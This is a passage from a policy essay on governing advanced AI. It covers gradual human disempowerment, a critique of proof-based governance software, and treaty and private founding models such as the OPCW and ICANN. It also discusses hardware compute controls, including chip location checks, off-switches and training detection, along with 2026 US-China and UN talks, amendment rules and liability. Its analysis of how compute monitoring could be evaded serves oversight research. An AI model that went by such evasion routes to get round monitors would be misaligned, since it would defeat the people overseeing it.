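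Another objection is that AI systems loyal to their users would notice the danger and help them resist it. That would help if people were losing power because they didn't understand what was happening, but it would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company can see where things are heading and still automate because its rivals will.

One can also doubt that power would end up with nobody. If automated firms grew rich, their owners or the officials who controlled them would probably gain influence, and the result would be a more familiar oligarchy. An oligarchy would be easier to fight than a process without a leader, though not necessarily easy. The argument also assumes that AI will outperform people in almost every important role and that societies won't choose to reserve some roles for human beings. Kulveit and colleagues offer a causal argument and historical comparisons, but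 neither can show how quickly the process would go or when it would become irreversible.

### Can software remove discretion?

Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has described a "narrow path" between domination, where power becomes too concentrated to challenge, and chaos, where competition destroys cooperation. In a self-published essay, *The Narrow Path Between Domination and Chaos*, Flyxion (2026) claims to show that the right software would rule out both.

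The design has three parts. Spherepop OS would keep a permanent history of events, including the limits people set on what may be done to them. Polyxan would reject any action without a machine-checkable proof that it obeyed the rules. PlenumHub would connect different agents and apply shared rules about harm to others. For example, an agent buying chemicals from another firm's agent would have to prove that the purchase satisfied both firms' policies and the hub's shared rules, and the hub would reject the purchase if any part of the proof failed. If somebody later found an error in the proof, every action that relied on it would automatically lose its authorisation, which could stop a pending delivery but couldn't reverse what had already been done, such as making a pathogen.

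Flyxion argues that domination requires someone to act without being open to challenge, which the system would prevent by requiring a proof for every action. Chaos requires actors to gain by pushing burdens onto others, and the hub would block such actions in advance. Flyxion concludes that neither outcome would be stable, whatever the agents' goals or abilities, assuming only that machines enforce the rules and that checking a proof always takes fewer resources than exploiting the system.

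The conclusion follows too easily, because the essay treats domination as action without valid certification. A computer could have confirmed that a slave-catcher met every requirement of the Fugitive Slave Act, and the person he seized would still have been under a master's power. The essay says mechanically checked proofs support its results. Such proofs can show that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people fear.

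The shared rules are where the power would lie. In PlenumHub, an action passes only if its cost to others, *X*, stays below a maximum:

*X* ≤ *X*max

Somebody has to decide what *X* measures and what its limit is. Suppose the limit is 10, one firm's system scores 4 and its rival's scores 7. If the first firm can get the limit lowered to 5, it shuts its rival out, and every proof in the system remains valid. Flyxion writes that humans stay in control by specifying the "invariants", the rules that no action may break, and that agents need to agree only on these and on how to check them. But disagreement over such rules is the main political problem, and saying that humans will write them doesn't settle which humans will.

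Software takes some discretion away from officials. An official who applies a rule by hand can favour a friend or punish an enemy, but a program that treats identical requests identically can't, unless someone wrote the favour into it. In Pettit's terms, this reduces the power to treat like cases differently. It doesn't reduce the power to choose the rule for everyone, and may increase it, because the rule-makers no longer need the cooperation of thousands of officials who might have refused to carry out a cruel order.

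A program that nobody can override may cut off a hospital because of a case its programmers didn't foresee, but anyone who can override it has the discretion the program was supposed to remove.

In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, to drain about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund was supposed to run entirely on published code, and some argued that the code was the contract, so the attacker had broken no rule. But most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to where investors could recover it. A minority refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. People had kept the power to change the rules, and those who disagreed could leave because anyone could copy the software and its records. Critics of a worldwide system that controlled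 access to chips, banks or data centres could not leave in the same way, because copying the code would not give them the machines.

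## Who would found, fund, enforce and amend such a system?

Nobody today has the authority to bind every country and company, so a worldwide system would have to begin with those willing to join. A private body can found and fund a shared technical standard, because anyone who ignores it mostly hurts themselves. A rule against dangerous AI needs governments to enforce it, and even then one capable country that stays outside can defeat it. The designs are least developed on how to correct the system later and who pays when it fails.

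### Founding by treaty

The United Nations Security Council comes closest to having authority over everyone, because it can make decisions that bind all UN members. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle do the same for dangerous AI, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, reports that in September the American representative told the Council that the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

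A treaty binds only the states that accept it, though that can be nearly all of them. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. The treaty created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check weapons stockpiles and chemical plants. The convention now has 193 member states, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

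The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. An AI treaty could copy this. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed a set of principles called the Paris Call for AI Security, and President Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to them. The convention's other advantage would be harder to reproduce, because chemical weapons had become much less useful to armies with better alternatives, whereas most governments want more AI.

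Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention could establish that Syria had cheated, but they had no means of punishing it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN's joint investigation with the OPCW in 2017, and the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

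### Founding without a treaty

Leading states can move faster. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Countries that join such a body later have to accept rules they didn't write. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November that small states often have no say over rules that affect them, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

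Stanger wants civil society to found the system. She once favoured universities, but now thinks they rely too much on AI companies for computing power and research credits. She argues that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. Independence does make the rules more trustworthy, but a federation of libraries can bind only its members and anyone who wants something from them.

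The management of internet names is the best precedent for founding such a system privately. A computer finds a website by looking up its name in a directory that starts from one master file, called the root. Jon Postel, an engineer, oversaw much of this work under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of the servers that held copies of the root to copy it from his machine instead of the official one. Most of them did, until the White House told him to reverse the change. Later that year the US government chose a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over. The government kept a supervisory contract until 2016.

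Anyone can publish a rival root, but a site listed only there would be invisible to almost everybody. ICANN therefore needs very little force to keep people using its root. It also has little ability or wish to stop misconduct. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru addresses, saying its job was to keep the internet working.

| Founder | Who is bound at first | Main weakness |
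|---|---|---|
| **States, by treaty** | States that ratify, and companies under their laws | Slow, and a state can stay out |
| **A few leading states** | Those states, and others that need their chips or markets | Later members had no say in the rules |
| **Companies** | The founding companies | They can change the rules or leave |
| **Civil society** | Members of the federation | No power over the leading developers |

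The choice of founder depends on the task. A private body could run a common format for agents' records, much as ICANN manages the root of the internet's domain name system, although ICANN had the backing of a powerful government, the United States, for its first 18 years. A limit on training dangerous models needs a law or a treaty.

### Stanger's price tag

Stanger gives the only cost estimates for a design of this type. A founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the "full federal architecture" would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

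The first estimate comes to about $10 million per institution, or $3.3 million a year. That could pay for a small technical team and its computers, so it is at least plausible. The second is much harder to assess because her article doesn't break it down. A footnote refers to a companion essay, available on request, for the method.

Funding such a system would be difficult, even at a small scale. Suppose each of the approximately 17,000 public library outlets in the United States bought a computer able to run a small model for $5,000 and hired two people at $100,000 a year each. At these invented prices, the computers would cost about $85 million once, and the staff would cost about $3.4 billion every year.

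Computers: 17,000 × $5,000 = $85 million

Staff for five years: 17,000 × 2 × $100,000 × 5 = $17 billion

The article doesn't explain the remaining $33 billion to $58 billion of Stanger's total, which might cover data centres, payments for local knowledge or a stronger shared model. It also omits the costs of running the system after the fifth year, replacing worn-out computers, defending thousands of small sites against hackers, and compensating people the system harms.

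Stanger puts the full build at about 2% of the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure this year. That is correct for the upper estimate of $15 billion a year (2.1%), while the lower estimate of $10 billion gives 1.4%. But the companies expect to earn their money back, while a library's AI would need a subsidy every year. The build would cost roughly as much per year as American public libraries now spend on everything.

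### What the money brings with it

Member states fund the OPCW, and the largest contributor has used this as leverage. In 2002 the United States, which supplied 22% of the budget, wanted to remove the director-general, José Bustani, and threatened to withhold its contribution. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful. Capping each country's share of the budget at, say, 5% would weaken such threats, though poorer members would have to pay more.

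ICANN gets most of its money from small fees that the domain-name industry pays for each name. No government can cut off this income, but ICANN depends on the industry it oversees. In 2020 it let Verisign, which runs .com, raise its prices, and Verisign agreed to give it $20 million over five years for work on internet security. Many owners of domain names objected. The payment may not have influenced the decision, but an overseer with a different source of income wouldn't have faced the suspicion that it did.

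Stanger would rely on philanthropy to start the federation and on public money for the full build. Donors can lose interest, and some made their fortunes in the companies the federation is meant to counterbalance. A legislature can cut the budget after an election. An endowment, which spends only its investment income, would be safer. But at a payout of 4% a year, it would need $250 billion to supply $10 billion annually, far more than any foundation has.

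International funding is even scarcer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung notes that the declaration from the Barbados summit names no donors.

### Why one outsider can be enough

Suppose ten countries have companies that can build the most capable models, and nine agree on a format for recording what AI agents do. The tenth will probably join too, because it would lose all nine of its partners by refusing, while each of the others would lose only one of nine.

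If the nine agree not to release a model that can help make a pathogen, the tenth can undo their restraint with a single release and also pick up customers who wanted the model. The tenth may therefore profit from staying outside the safety rule, and profit more the better the others comply, whereas it would lose by staying outside the standard.

Rules against local harm, such as a duty to test hospital software, are less fragile because they protect each country's own patients whatever other countries do.

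*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that controlling AI is much harder than past arms control. The working paper treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and obstacles to enforcement. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and identifies eight ways in which AI is harder to control. For example, nobody can separate AI's military uses from its civilian ones, and entering the field is cheaper. As evidence, Dasdan cites Russia and Ukraine, whose drone use rose from dozens a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons.

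The argument is structurally sound, but a war is the least favourable test of cooperation. Dasdan also counts verification of AI limits as impossible, but whether it is possible depends on what is being verified.

### What hardware can check today

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. An inspector can count chips far more easily than judge what a model has learned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. The ratings rely on published engineering research and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some of the 20 fall into more than one group, depending on the version.

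| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, inspections of data centres, export controls, refusing service to a cloud customer |
| **Needs ordinary engineering** | Identity checks for large cloud customers, a register of chips, locating chips by software |
| **Needs research** | Counting calculations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, built-in off-switches |
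| **Speculative** | Training that starts only when several governments sign digitally, chips that can't be linked into large clusters |

The methods in the top row work best when the data centre's owner cooperates. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to disguise the work. Even without disguise, 95% may be too low. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 other jobs. Only about one flag in six would be correct, so inspectors would need another way to narrow the list.

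Locating a chip is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The servers could detect that a chip sold to Singapore had left the region, but not what the chip was doing.

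A treaty that limited training would need the methods in the third row. One proposed off-switch would scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%, so space is not the obstacle. Chips already in data centres would not have the switch, and chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years to get it widely into use, a total of five and a half to eight years.

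The method also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this advantage may disappear before the development work is finished. Training is also getting easier to spread across locations. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest of these models is a twelfth the size of the one Stanger's laptop chip can run, so the danger from this route is still fairly small.

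The political problems with a remote shutdown switch may be harder to solve than the technical ones. Whoever could switch off chips remotely would have power over every country that used them, which many governments would refuse to accept. Requiring several governments to agree to each shutdown would reduce that power, but it would also let one of them protect a violator, and nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Mottley wants a different kind of switch, which would give a small state control over AI used inside its own borders. She told the summit that Barbados should be able to turn off AI it has bought, as a condition of the purchase.

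Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals and cameras to detect tampering. This standard is sensible if inspectors can respond in time. They may have months to act after someone breaks the seals on a uranium store before anyone has a bomb, but a finished model can be copied in an afternoon.

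### A four-month head start

Rules for the leading developers also become less effective as other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model in January would appear in an open-weight one around May.

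Four months is useful against some threats. If a company found that a model could break into common software, it could warn the developers, and many users would have time to install the fixes. Four months is much less useful against a new disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast.

The four-month estimate describes general ability, and a particular skill could spread faster or more slowly. If the leaders paused, others might also take longer than four months to overtake them, because followers learn from the leaders' products and published ideas and might slow down too. Still, off-switches would need five and a half years, so the conclusion would hold even if the true lag were several times longer than estimated. Controlling the leading firms gives time to prepare defences, but a lasting ban would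 also have to cover open developers in every country that has capable ones.

### The talks in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not agreed to limit it. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

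Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November 19 meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Anews reports in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

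A warning channel can work without penalties, since both countries gain from avoiding a misunderstanding. The military pledge is harder to rely on because neither side can see whether the other's officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or just approved it. The terms made public include no inspections.

The United States also uses chip controls, the strongest enforcement tool available now, to compete with China. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington extended the controls to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose the leverage that a future treaty would need.

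The UN has new bodies but little power over developers. Its 40-member scientific panel published its first report in July, just before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate about AI. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

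In Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants national rules that fit together instead of one model for all. The organisers never meant to negotiate formal rules at the summit, according to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

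Two days later a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-sponsored resolution on the civilian uses of AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 abstentions, while CNews counts 42. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Its Russian sponsors say it warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

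Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that an AI governance treaty might take many years. After years of discussion, countries agreed in November only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that these talks proceed by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

### Rules that are hard to capture and easy to repair

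Making a rule harder to change helps protect it from corruption but also makes its flaws harder to fix. Suppose a board of nine governs an AI system, and each member independently has a 30% chance of being captured by a company or government that wants to misuse the system. Captured members vote for bad changes and against good ones, and the other members do the opposite.

| Votes needed to change a rule | Chance that captured members can pass a bad change | Chance that they can block a good one |
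|---|---|---|
| **5 of 9** | 10% | 10% |
| **6 of 9** | 2.5% | 27% |
| **7 of 9** | 0.4% | 54% |
| **9 of 9** | 0.002% | 96% |

Raising the requirement from five votes to seven makes a hostile takeover of the rules about 23 times less likely, but it leaves the board with less than an even chance of being able to fix a mistake. Real members are also not independent. A government that could pressure four of them at once could block any change that needed six votes.

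AI rules will need frequent amendment. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want to raise the threshold tenfold. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so at that pace the new threshold would be as out of date in 20 months as the present one is now. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so automatically. Another difficulty, which the UN panel describes in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that by the time the evidence for a rule is clear, it may be too late to act.

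The Chemical Weapons Convention has two amendment procedures. A change to the main text fails if even one state votes against it at the amendment conference. A technical change to the lists of chemicals can pass if no state objects within a set period, and members can still vote on it if one does. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type the lists didn't cover. The members added Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June, 27 months after the attack. That was quick for a treaty, but an AI treaty on the same schedule would fall more than four doublings behind.

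An AI governance system could require a high supermajority to change its basic rights and limits, and let a technical panel adjust thresholds by simple majority. Lobbying would then focus on the panel, because a threshold can determine which companies stay in business. As a safeguard, the members could let the panel move a threshold only within a range they had approved.

When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to win again to keep it, which gives weaker parties some leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, so in 1995 states without nuclear weapons could ask for promises on disarmament in return for extending it. They agreed to make it permanent and lost that bargaining power. For a ban on catastrophic acts, though, repeated renewals are risky because losing a single vote would end the ban. With a 90% chance of renewal each time, the ban has only a 59%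 chance of surviving five renewals.

Emergencies require decisions within hours, and the important choice is what happens if members can't agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A suspect's allies therefore can't easily protect it. Yet no member had used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return. An AI governance system could use the same default for inspections and the opposite default for shutdowns, as with the 72-hour limit on a kill switch.

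### Who is liable?

Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. That covers the developer's mistakes, but victims need someone else to sue if the supervisor wrongly shuts down a hospital's AI or fails to stop an attack it was supposed to catch.

International bodies are a poor model here because they usually have legal immunity. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN had immunity. In 2016 the UN apologised for not doing enough and promised to raise $400 million, but governments gave only a small fraction of that. A global AI supervisor with the same immunity could cause great harm without having to compensate the victims. ICANN is easier to challenge because it is an ordinary non-profit with an independent review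 procedure. In 2015 a review panel ruled against it for how it had handled an application to run .africa.

Liability also changes how a supervisor behaves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent is attacking a bank. A shutdown would cost an innocent owner $1 million, and a successful attack would cost the bank $10 million.

Expected cost of stopping the agent: 0.8 × $1 million = $0.8 million

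Expected cost of waiting: 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

The supervisor should stop the agent. But if the supervisor has to pay only for mistaken shutdowns, it saves money by waiting, and if it pays only for attacks it misses, it will stop agents on the slightest suspicion. It has the right incentive only if it pays for both, but then one bad week could bankrupt it.

Nuclear liability law offers a partial answer. Many countries make a plant's operator pay for an accident without requiring victims to prove fault, but they cap the amount and require insurance or other financial cover. An AI supervisor could pay for both kinds of error from an insurance fund financed by levies on developers, with a government guarantee for losses above the cap. The members would have to waive the supervisor's immunity for such claims when they founded it, because they would have much less reason to do so after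 the first disaster.
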